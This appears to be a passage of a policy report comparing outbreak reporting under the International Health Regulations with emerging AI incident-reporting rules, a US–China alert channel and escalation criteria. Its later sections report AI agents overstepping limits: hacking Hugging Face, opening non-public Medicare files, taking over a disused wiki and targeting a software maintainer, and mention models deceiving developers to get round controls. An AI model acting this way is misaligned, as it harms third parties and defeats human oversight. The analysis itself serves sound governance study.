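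South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at sequencing. The bans may also have reduced the benefits of cooperation, because South African scientists warned that cancelled flights would delay their laboratory supplies. The bans could have given people more time to get booster vaccinations only if they had covered every country with cases, and the variant was soon spreading in Europe and North America anyway.

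South Africa kept reporting after the bans, and its scientists announced two more Omicron lineages, BA.4 and BA.5, in April 2022. The country had independent laboratories and a free press, so its government could hardly have kept a new variant secret for long. A government with more control over its scientists might have concluded from the bans that it should hide the next variant.

Governments often impose trade and travel barriers against WHO's advice, as 47 states did during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that governments use barriers as political cover because they fear losing support at home if they appear to do nothing. If she is right, better scientific advice from WHO will not reduce trade losses much, because the barriers serve a political purpose.

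Declaring an emergency may even make matters worse. *Provoking Barriers*, an article on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, reports that close to 25% of states imposed barriers against WHO's advice in both 2009 and 2014. It argues that declaring a PHEIC can encourage such barriers when governments face no consequences for ignoring WHO's recommendations.

Events in May 2026 fit this argument. On 17 May, WHO announced the Ebola emergency and advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, warning that such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings. The next day, the United States announced restrictions on visitors from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). WHO's first report had listed no cases in South Sudan. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola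 risk rises* (2026) says that the declaration prompted governments to step up their measures, though some might have reacted just as quickly to news of Ebola without it.

Uganda had reported two confirmed cases by 22 May, both linked to the DRC, and WHO knew of no further spread among their contacts. Canada and the United Arab Emirates still joined the United States in banning travellers from Uganda. Diana Atwine, the senior official at Uganda's health ministry, said that blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly", according to The Standard's *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions*. On 30 May Tedros urged governments to reconsider, warning that travel bans could discourage transparency, according to Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026).

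By then Uganda had closed its own border with the DRC. It had a stronger reason than Canada, because it shares a long border with the affected region. Still, Uganda ignored WHO's advice when it felt threatened, even though it had just complained of unfair treatment.

### Does fear of restrictions slow reporting?

Reporting an outbreak can clearly be expensive, but it is harder to show that the expense makes governments report later. The timing of reports between 1996 and 2014 suggests that some delays came from governments' unwillingness to report as well as from weak surveillance. This matters for policy because new laboratories do little to speed up reporting by a government that already knows about an outbreak. A good test of whether expense delays reporting would compare countries with similar surveillance but different amounts of trade to lose, or follow the same countries as the rewards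 and penalties for reporting changed.

Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) used the second approach in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, compiling reports of meningococcal meningitis to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. In 1987 many countries reported an outbreak connected with the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Pilgrims then faced stricter vaccination requirements, which gave governments a new reason to keep quiet. Governments gained a new reason to report after another large outbreak in 1996 led to an international scheme that supplied vaccine to countries reporting meningitis.

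Reporting changed in the expected direction both times. It fell after the stricter requirements, particularly in countries that had previously reported few cases, and rose after 1996 among countries that had not reported outbreaks before. In our model, these changes correspond to a rise in *T* followed by a rise in *B*. They are the best evidence here that governments respond to incentives, and they support offering quick help to governments on the condition that they report.

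Other explanations are possible. Vaccinated pilgrims may have brought less meningitis home, leaving less to report after 1987. Aid workers who delivered vaccine after 1996 may also have helped countries find cases. A vaccination requirement for pilgrims is also a much smaller sanction than a ban on flights. A government that would report meningitis in return for vaccine might still hide a disease that has no vaccine, such as Bundibugyo.

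### How quickly do outbreaks come to light?

Researchers have measured reporting speed several times, usually from the dates that WHO and outbreak mailing lists published. Chan and colleagues made the first large estimate in 2010. Kluberg and colleagues used the same method and added outbreaks up to 2014. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* covers 2017 to 2019.

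| Study | Outbreaks | Median time to discovery | Median time for the news to travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 281 worldwide, 1996–2009 | 23 days | 32 days from start to public communication |
| Kluberg and colleagues | 347 worldwide, 1996–2014 | 20 days | 32 days from start to public communication |
| WHO African Region study | African region, 2017–2019 | 8 days | 3 days to notification |

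Chan and colleagues estimated that discovery was speeding up by 7.3% a year and public communication by 6.2%. With five more years of data, Kluberg and colleagues found slower improvement, at 5.5% and 2.5%. But while an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year took more than 102 days to discover before 2007, none did afterwards. Africa was slowest overall, with medians of 27 days to discovery and 43 to public communication, compared with 5 and 19 in the Western Pacific, which includes China.

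The African figures for 2017 to 2019 look much better, but they come from a different method, so they can't show how much the region has improved since 2014. Within those three years, median detection time fell from 14 days to 4, while median notification time rose from 1 day to 4. Notification may have slowed because officials who detect an outbreak earlier have less evidence and take longer to decide whether to report it. Changes in the mix of diseases could also affect the medians, since vaccine-preventable diseases took a median of 28 days to detect, compared with 2 for diseases that spread through food or water.

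The health organisation Resolve to Save Lives promotes a 7-1-7 target, under which countries should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify public health authorities within 1 day and complete the first response measures within another 7. The median detection time for the African outbreaks in 2019 was 4 days, so at least half met the 7-day standard, but more than half missed the 1-day standard for notification.

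The response to the 2026 Ebola outbreak missed the target's first step. Even if the outbreak had started with the health worker who fell ill on 24 April, the alert on 5 May would have come after 11 days, and sequencing later put the start in February. The target has an advantage over the IHR because its clock starts with the outbreak and not with an official's conclusion, so a country cannot meet it by delaying its assessment. But someone has to work out the start date afterwards, and it can move by months, as it did in Ituri.

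### How much credit does the treaty deserve?

Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after the current IHR took effect in June 2007. Afterwards, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day. They describe this as an 84% reduction in delay, which overstates the change. If the chance of discovery stayed the same from day to day, an 84% increase in that chance would shorten the average delay by about 46%, which would still be a large improvement.

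But when they moved the dividing line to June of other years, they found the largest improvement around 2005, two years before the rules took effect. The World Health Assembly adopted the IHR in May 2005, so governments may have started to prepare early. The improvement could also be a response to SARS, or part of a steady trend that would show up wherever they drew the line. The estimates for 2005 and 2007 overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

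Public communication is closer than discovery to what the duty to notify was meant to change, but it did not become significantly faster after June 2007. If the treaty had worked mainly by persuading reluctant governments to report outbreaks, public communication should have sped up. Outbreaks were discovered sooner, but the world heard about them only slightly faster, if at all. Better laboratories and wider internet access seem to explain this pattern better than a greater willingness to report among health ministries. The IHR may still deserve part of the credit for faster discovery, since they also require countries to improve surveillance.

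Other researchers give the treaty more credit. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* measures how long WHO's reports lagged behind those on ProMED, and attributes a narrowing of the gap to the adoption of the 2005 rules. But the gap had already fallen sharply in 2003, the year of SARS, and the researchers warn that this may have produced spurious results. They also found an association between the gap and civil liberties. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links shorter lags to internet use and press freedom, which both help doctors and journalists get news out. In our model, they raise *q*, the chance of exposure, even without a treaty.

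Almost every state joined the IHR at the same time, so it is nearly impossible to separate these causes by comparing countries bound by the rules with countries that are not. Comparing diseases would work better. Of the 347 outbreaks that Kluberg and colleagues collected, 142 were cholera, plague or yellow fever, which governments already had to report under the old rules. The new duty should have made the most difference to the other 205. If reporting sped up equally for both groups after 2007, something other than the wider duty was probably responsible. Kluberg and colleagues did not run this test because they had too few outbreaks each year to separate them by type of disease.

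All of these studies also miss the outbreaks that governments hid successfully, because they include only outbreaks that WHO eventually published. An outbreak that a government hid for a year before admitting it appears in the data as a very long delay. If the treaty persuaded some governments to report outbreaks late instead of never, the average delay would have risen even though reporting had improved.

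The global studies also measure when the public learned of an outbreak, whereas the IHR require governments to notify WHO, which they often do in confidence. If a government notified WHO within a day but announced nothing for a month, the studies would record a month's delay. WHO knows when it received each notification. Once an outbreak is over, it could publish that date alongside the date of the first known case, so that anyone could check whether governments have become quicker to notify it.

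## Which AI warning arrangements resemble the health rules?

No AI arrangement has all the main parts of the International Health Regulations (IHR): a threshold for reporting, a contact office in each country, a deadline, and a procedure for checking rumours. The closest imitation is a 2026 research proposal, which includes only the threshold. Laws in the European Union, California and China set thresholds and deadlines, but they require companies to report to regulators and do not require governments to warn each other. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has published what it would have to report.

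### A threshold modelled on Annex 2

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, worked out criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Most of them belong to a research taskforce at the non-profit Arcadia Impact. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, including health, finance and nuclear safety, and kept eight. Someone assessing an incident goes through them in order:

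1. Was AI one of the causes?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military?
3. Did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control of the system?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that they should count as one?
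5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and does that harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The third criterion is modelled on the diseases that governments must always report under Annex 2 of the IHR. A single case of smallpox must be reported even if nobody else catches it. Similarly, an assessor would escalate the theft of a model's weights before anyone had misused them. Gomez and colleagues justify this by noting that there may be little time to intervene, the harm could be severe and irreversible, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. For example, a developer may know that its weights were stolen but not what the thief is doing with them.

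The AI list is harder to apply than the health list. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but a company and its regulator could disagree for weeks about whether an agent that ignored an instruction had escaped the developer's control.

An incident is classed as "escalate", meaning that governments need to coordinate, if it is on this list or if it causes severe harm and spreads across borders. A near miss, or a less serious incident that matters to other countries, is an "alert", meaning that governments should share information or offer help. Anything else is a "discard". The alert gives assessors a middle option, which WHO's Emergency Committee lacked in January 2020.

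### Ten incidents and what the criteria missed

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents, asking at which step each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the result changed. Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts, and three were discarded.

- **Escalate:** a Chinese-linked group's use of the coding tool Claude Code for espionage, a flood of sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, Russian influence campaigns, and a Russian-linked network of websites that fed propaganda into AI training data.
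- **Alert:** an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
- **Discard:** an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, military targeting by AI, and a school shooting whose perpetrator had earlier had violent conversations that OpenAI's systems flagged.

The criteria worked best for single, severe events in which AI had a clear role. The espionage campaign qualified for immediate escalation, although espionage is not clearly any of the three things on the list. But the test was small, and the people who wrote the criteria also marked the results, without an independent answer key. The two Russian cases are also not fully separate, because they share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue.

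Harms that build up gradually were the hardest to assess. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might rate only level 2 or 3 for severity, so the case escalated only after the fourth criterion let the assessors treat the images as a single incident. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any one category, because the categories don't cover distress, dependence or loss of dignity well. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but there was no rule for adding these scores up. The assessors therefore seem to have relied more on their judgement of the total harm than on the scale when they decided to escalate.

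The psychological harm also had no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A harm that exists everywhere all the time always meets the test of crossing borders, so it would trigger a constant warning. Such a warning is useless, but without any warning the harm goes unnoticed.

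Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set level. Health workers similarly watch for illness above the expected level. Doing this for chatbots would require developers to agree on what to count and to measure it continuously, since otherwise each company would in effect choose its own normal level.

The criteria can also fail because nobody has the information needed to apply them. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors found the Russian campaigns, and no AI developer's systems had shown any sign of them. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, conclude that an escalation system needs agreed links to organisations that already look for such campaigns. WHO similarly learns of outbreaks by scanning the news and through its contacts with doctors.

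The ricin case failed the criteria, apparently at the first one, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Annex 2 of the health rules, by contrast, covers events of unknown cause. Some filter is necessary, since without the first criterion every poisoning plot would become a possible AI incident. But a government that wanted to keep quiet could use that criterion as an excuse to wait, by saying that it was still investigating whether AI had played a part.

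The framework has no contact offices, no deadline for reporting and no procedure for questioning a silent government. It would help officials decide whether to send a warning, but they would still need a contact office to receive it.

### Laws that make companies report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the Act and sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models. China relies partly on its general cybersecurity rules.

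| Rules | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
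| China's cyber incident rules (2025) | Organisations that run networks | Cyber incidents above a set level of seriousness | Cyberspace regulators, or sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure | 1 to 4 hours for the first report |
| China's generative AI rules (2023) | Providers of AI services to the public | Illegal content | The relevant authorities | No deadline in hours |

China's deadlines for reporting cyber incidents are by far the shortest, but they apply to events such as hacks and data leaks. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that an unreleased model could attack power stations, neither set of Chinese rules would clearly require it to report this, because the model would not yet have attacked anything or produced illegal content for the public.

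In Europe and California, the time limit generally runs from when the company discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. This leaves less room for delay than the IHR's 24-hour limit, which starts only after an assessment. But 15 days is a long time if an AI agent is running out of control on someone else's servers.

The American and European rules also mostly require reports only after harm has happened. Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only trigger they found in either law that clearly works without confirmed harm is SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The EU's Code partly fills this gap by asking companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, within five days.

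California counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below the threshold. The EU's wording is harder to apply, because one of its triggers is a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and an engineer dealing with a malfunctioning model could hardly tell whether that had happened.

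Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's approach to computer failures in finance, which uses several moderate thresholds, such as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, or more than 24 hours of disruption. Even under pressure, officials can count clients and hours. As with Annex 2, an event can qualify in more than one way, but Annex 2 relies on judgement and sets no numbers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, so a European regulator officially learned of an incident that California did not require the American company to report.

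GovAI criticises the European rules too, because they do not require an independent investigation. It also says the public learned about the recent incidents only from researchers, AI companies, the victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require reports. WHO likewise first heard about the pneumonia in Wuhan from public reports.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents. Immediate disclosure is stricter than California's 15-day deadline, but the requirement means little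 until companies know which incidents to report and to whom.

Regulators can punish companies for failing to report, a power WHO does not have over governments. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

But none of these laws requires a government to pass a report on to a rival. The AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement to protect it. Chinese rules from 2021 could hinder some warnings, because they forbid people to give details of an undisclosed flaw in a digital product to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If regulators apply these rules to AI models, a researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in four companies' models could tell each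 foreign company about its own model but could not send the details to a foreign government.

### The US–China channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out export controls on AI chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This was sensible, because chips are a major dispute between the two countries, and either side might withhold warnings if it could trade them for concessions. Indonesia's dispute over vaccines affected its H5N1 warnings in this way in 2008.

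President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the channel in Washington later that week. The White House said they would establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned a channel for "AI-related incidents" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November.

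The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". Both governments probably mean the same technology, but the wording could matter if an ordinary chatbot or factory software caused an accident. An official who did not want to report the accident could argue that the system was not superintelligent.

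The bigger problem is that the public statements do not define an incident under either name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). An incident involving a military AI system might therefore belong to either channel, and an official could lose time deciding which to use.

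In remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide.

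He described the channel as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Taken literally, this would cover an American agent that broke into a Chinese company, but not an American discovery of a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model or a Chinese request for an explanation of suspicious activity. The IHR provide for both of these last two kinds of message.

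As of 17 November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel, what was reportable or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A channel would help most when such a mistake is possible. If an AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network without orders to attack, Beijing would want to hear from Washington that nobody had ordered it before deciding how to respond, and would need some reason to believe this.

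Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua reported that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

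The two accounts of the meeting agree on the general aim of human control of weapons, but that is a different subject from incident reports. An official on duty in Beijing could not tell from either account when to call Washington. The governments may have settled such details in private. If not, their leaders' next chance to do so is expected in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The American side also needs companies to give it information to pass on. In mid-October, the Super Intelligence Force was only starting to design the process for companies to report to the federal government. Until that process works, the White House could agree to warn China within an hour and still first learn of an incident from the news.

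### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September, the day after Bessent made his proposal, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a very different initiative. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

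The signatories ask companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and improve transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

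"Shared reporting" most naturally means governments exchanging reports of incidents. Because the Call sets no deadline, it could also mean something weaker, such as a common form for companies to fill in or a database that officials update every few months. The proposed institution would also bring states together over capabilities, whereas an outbreak warning concerns an event. A model might pass a capability threshold without harming anyone, while a less capable one might cause an accident that other countries need to know about immediately.

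The Call is not binding and does not create an agency or set any thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at launch. The American and Chinese absences matter most, because many of the leading AI companies are from those two countries. China's absence from WHO's influenza network delayed foreign work on the 1957 pandemic virus.

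The signatories have some information, because the European Commission is one of them and its AI Office receives reports from foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. If OpenAI reports an incident to the AI Office, the Commission could warn other signatories, as far as its confidentiality rules allow. This route would not cover incidents at a Chinese developer that does no business in Europe or in an American government project.

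UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the same day and endorsed exploring an institution. Trump, by contrast, said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. An international body that only relayed warnings would not regulate anyone, but the Call combines reporting with standards and verification. A government that rejects the standards would probably reject the reporting too.

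### Which parts are missing?

The table shows which of the four main parts of the IHR each arrangement has. The first three rows cover companies reporting to regulators, so they are only rough equivalents.

| Arrangement | Threshold | Contact point | Deadline | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, mostly after harm | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | The Commission can demand information and test models |
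| California's SB 53 | Yes, mostly after harm | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days or 24 hours | The public can report incidents too |
| Chinese rules | Yes, for cyber incidents and illegal content | Several regulators | 1 to 4 hours for cyber incidents | Regulators can investigate companies |
| Gomez and colleagues' framework | Yes, eight criteria | No | No | No |
| US–China channel | None published | None published | "Swiftly" | None announced |
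| Call for Control | No | No | No | Mentioned as a task for a future institution |

The Call's "verification" probably means checking that developers or governments meet agreed standards. Under the IHR, verification means asking a government whether a rumour is true, which is quicker.

The US–China channel could borrow the IHR's 24-hour limit for a first reply. If each side had to acknowledge questions within a day, the other would at least know that its message had reached someone responsible. A quick reply would not guarantee a useful answer, as WHO found when it asked China about Guangdong in December 2002.

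### A direct line or an international body?

One argument for a direct line is that both countries already want one. Bessent argues that the United States and China can compete and still share an interest in avoiding accidents and misunderstandings. On a direct line, each government can also decide what to disclose without worrying that 190 others will read it. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. A direct message can also be faster. In January 2020, the head of the American CDC heard about Wuhan from his Chinese counterpart before WHO's alert.

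LaRoche agrees that crisis contacts are valuable, citing those between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War, but doubts that a crisis line is much use without agreement on when to use it and how to respond. A bilateral channel also depends on the relationship between the two governments. Either could stop answering during a dispute over Taiwan or trade, when the risk of misreading an incident would be greatest.

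The channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves out every other country. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026. Washington would have no reason to report that to Beijing, and Australia is not part of the channel, though its prime minister did sign the Call.

Stubb, Støre and the other signatories argue for wider cooperation partly on these grounds. They want countries in all regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which a warning system between two great powers would not provide. Guterres said that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Gomez and Machado add that patterns spread over several developers become visible only if someone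 can combine their data, since a flaw that looks isolated at one company may also have appeared at others.

Supporters of an international body have yet to explain how it would get warnings from the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. The United States has left WHO and is unlikely to accept a new institution with powers over its most valuable companies. China has not signed the Call either, although it agreed to the bilateral channel within a week of receiving the proposal. An institution that began with the current signatories could agree on definitions and practise exchanging reports, but at first most of its information would come from what American and Chinese companies chose to tell it or had to tell the EU.

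The two approaches could support each other. For example, Washington and Beijing could adopt a threshold developed by a wider group, much as Gomez and colleagues adapted theirs from health and finance. Neither government would have to join the group or accept its standards. The Call's signatories could ask both governments for a copy of any alert about a third country, with the sensitive details removed. Neither government has said publicly that the channel provides for this.

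## Where does the comparison with outbreaks hold for AI, and where does it fail?

An AI warning can be more useful than an outbreak report, because the receiver can often repair the affected system within days, while a new vaccine takes months. But such a warning is usually harder to obtain. A private company tends to hold the evidence, some incidents end before anyone outside notices them, and a rival government has little way of checking that an intrusion was an accident.

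### Who sees the event first?

Doctors and local officials usually notice an outbreak first, and a government can order them to report it. The first to notice an AI incident may be the developer, the victim or outside researchers, and the government that should send the warning may have no authority over them.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and tools, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after the announcement, and the two companies first spoke about it around 20 July. Much of this account comes from unnamed people. OpenAI said the account contained inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

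In Australia, the developer knew before the government did. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded this internally by 12 August and emailed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

| Incident in 2026 | Date | Developer knew | Victim knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
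| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | After 16 July | By 16 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| Medicare statistics site | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September | Late September |
| Dormant German wiki | Spring | Before September | – | Early September, from Reuters |

OpenAI did not find the incident for up to 55 of the 84 days, so it knew about the incident for at least 29. A rule like the 24-hour limit in the International Health Regulations (IHR) would have shortened only the time after OpenAI found it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

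Australia lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and often found hoaxes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. They saw the email after almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. Countries have National IHR Focal Points so that a foreign warning about an outbreak does not wait in a public inbox. A Chinese developer whose agent had entered an American agency's computers would probably have even less idea whom to contact.

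OpenAI has since become faster, telling the New South Wales state government about another incident within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. Dave Orr of its rival Anthropic told the same hearing that his company would have notified Australia within days. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had all disclosed incidents months late.

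OpenAI also has voluntary deadlines for publishing incidents, which it announced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but sets no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that cases affecting third parties go on this slower track, as the attack on Hugging Face would have. The incidents that matter most to outsiders therefore have no publication deadline, although OpenAI now promises to tell affected parties immediately.

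A government will find an AI warning harder to send than an outbreak warning, because it first has to hear from a company. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both the United States and China would need domestic reporting systems before they could warn each other. Developers do have one advantage. They can search old records for incidents, while a health ministry can't re-examine every past patient who had a cough. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing billions of past test and training runs.

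### Can it stay hidden?

An outbreak usually becomes harder to hide as it grows, because patients travel and doctors talk. The agent's visit to the Medicare site took about an hour and caused no illness. Services Australia learned of it from OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had said nothing, the incident might never have become known.

Other incidents came out against the developer's wishes, or at least without its help. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. Reuters revealed the German wiki case, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused site. OpenAI had known about it and said it had kept quiet because the activity was not a security incident. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that in October American researchers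 described a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent gathering information from a map app. Tencent then conceded that some agents had browsed the web in ways it had not intended.

All these agents left traces on other people's computers. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its own laboratory leaves no such traces, so others would learn of it only if an employee spoke out or another developer found the same capability. That makes warnings about capabilities the easiest to withhold.

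### What would make a developer report?

The condition for reporting an outbreak, *B* + *qR* ≥ (1 − *q*)*T*, also applies to a company. Here *B* is the help the company gets for reporting, *T* is lost business, *R* is the penalty if its silence is exposed, and *q* is the chance of exposure.

If outsiders expose concealment only 20% of the time, and the invented values *B* = 20 and *T* = 100 stay the same, the condition becomes 20 + 0.2*R* ≥ 80. The penalty must then be at least 300, or three times the cost of reporting. With a 62% chance of exposure, a penalty of 30 was enough. Nobody knows the real chance for AI companies, because nobody can count the cases that stay hidden.

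If the penalty has to be three times the loss from reporting, existing fines look small. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be enough only when that loss is at most 1% of turnover, and California's maximum of $1 million would offset a loss of about $330,000. A company exposed for not reporting would also lose trust, which could cost it far more than the fine, but managers who look only a few months ahead may not give this much weight. In July, for example, OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market flotation, which is a bad time to disclose embarrassing news.

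| Situation | Chance of exposure | *B* | *T* | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20 | 100 | 300 |
| More help | 20% | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Smaller loss from reporting | 20% | 20 | 70 | 180 |
| Exposure twice as likely | 40% | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Both more help and likelier exposure | 40% | 50 | 100 | 25 |

Doubling the chance of exposure cuts the necessary penalty by two-thirds, because the company is more likely to be penalized and can expect to save less by keeping quiet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside experts who test models, and a system for collecting reports of harm after a model's release. These measures could make exposure more likely.

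Whistleblower protection matters even at a company with an internal reporting process. Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible incident, but the company's safety teams decide whether to publish it, so an employee who disagrees needs another way to report it. Police in Wuhan showed in January 2020 how easily a government can stop people from reporting outside official channels. Chinese AI companies also have their own reasons for silence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that they are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which is already weak abroad.

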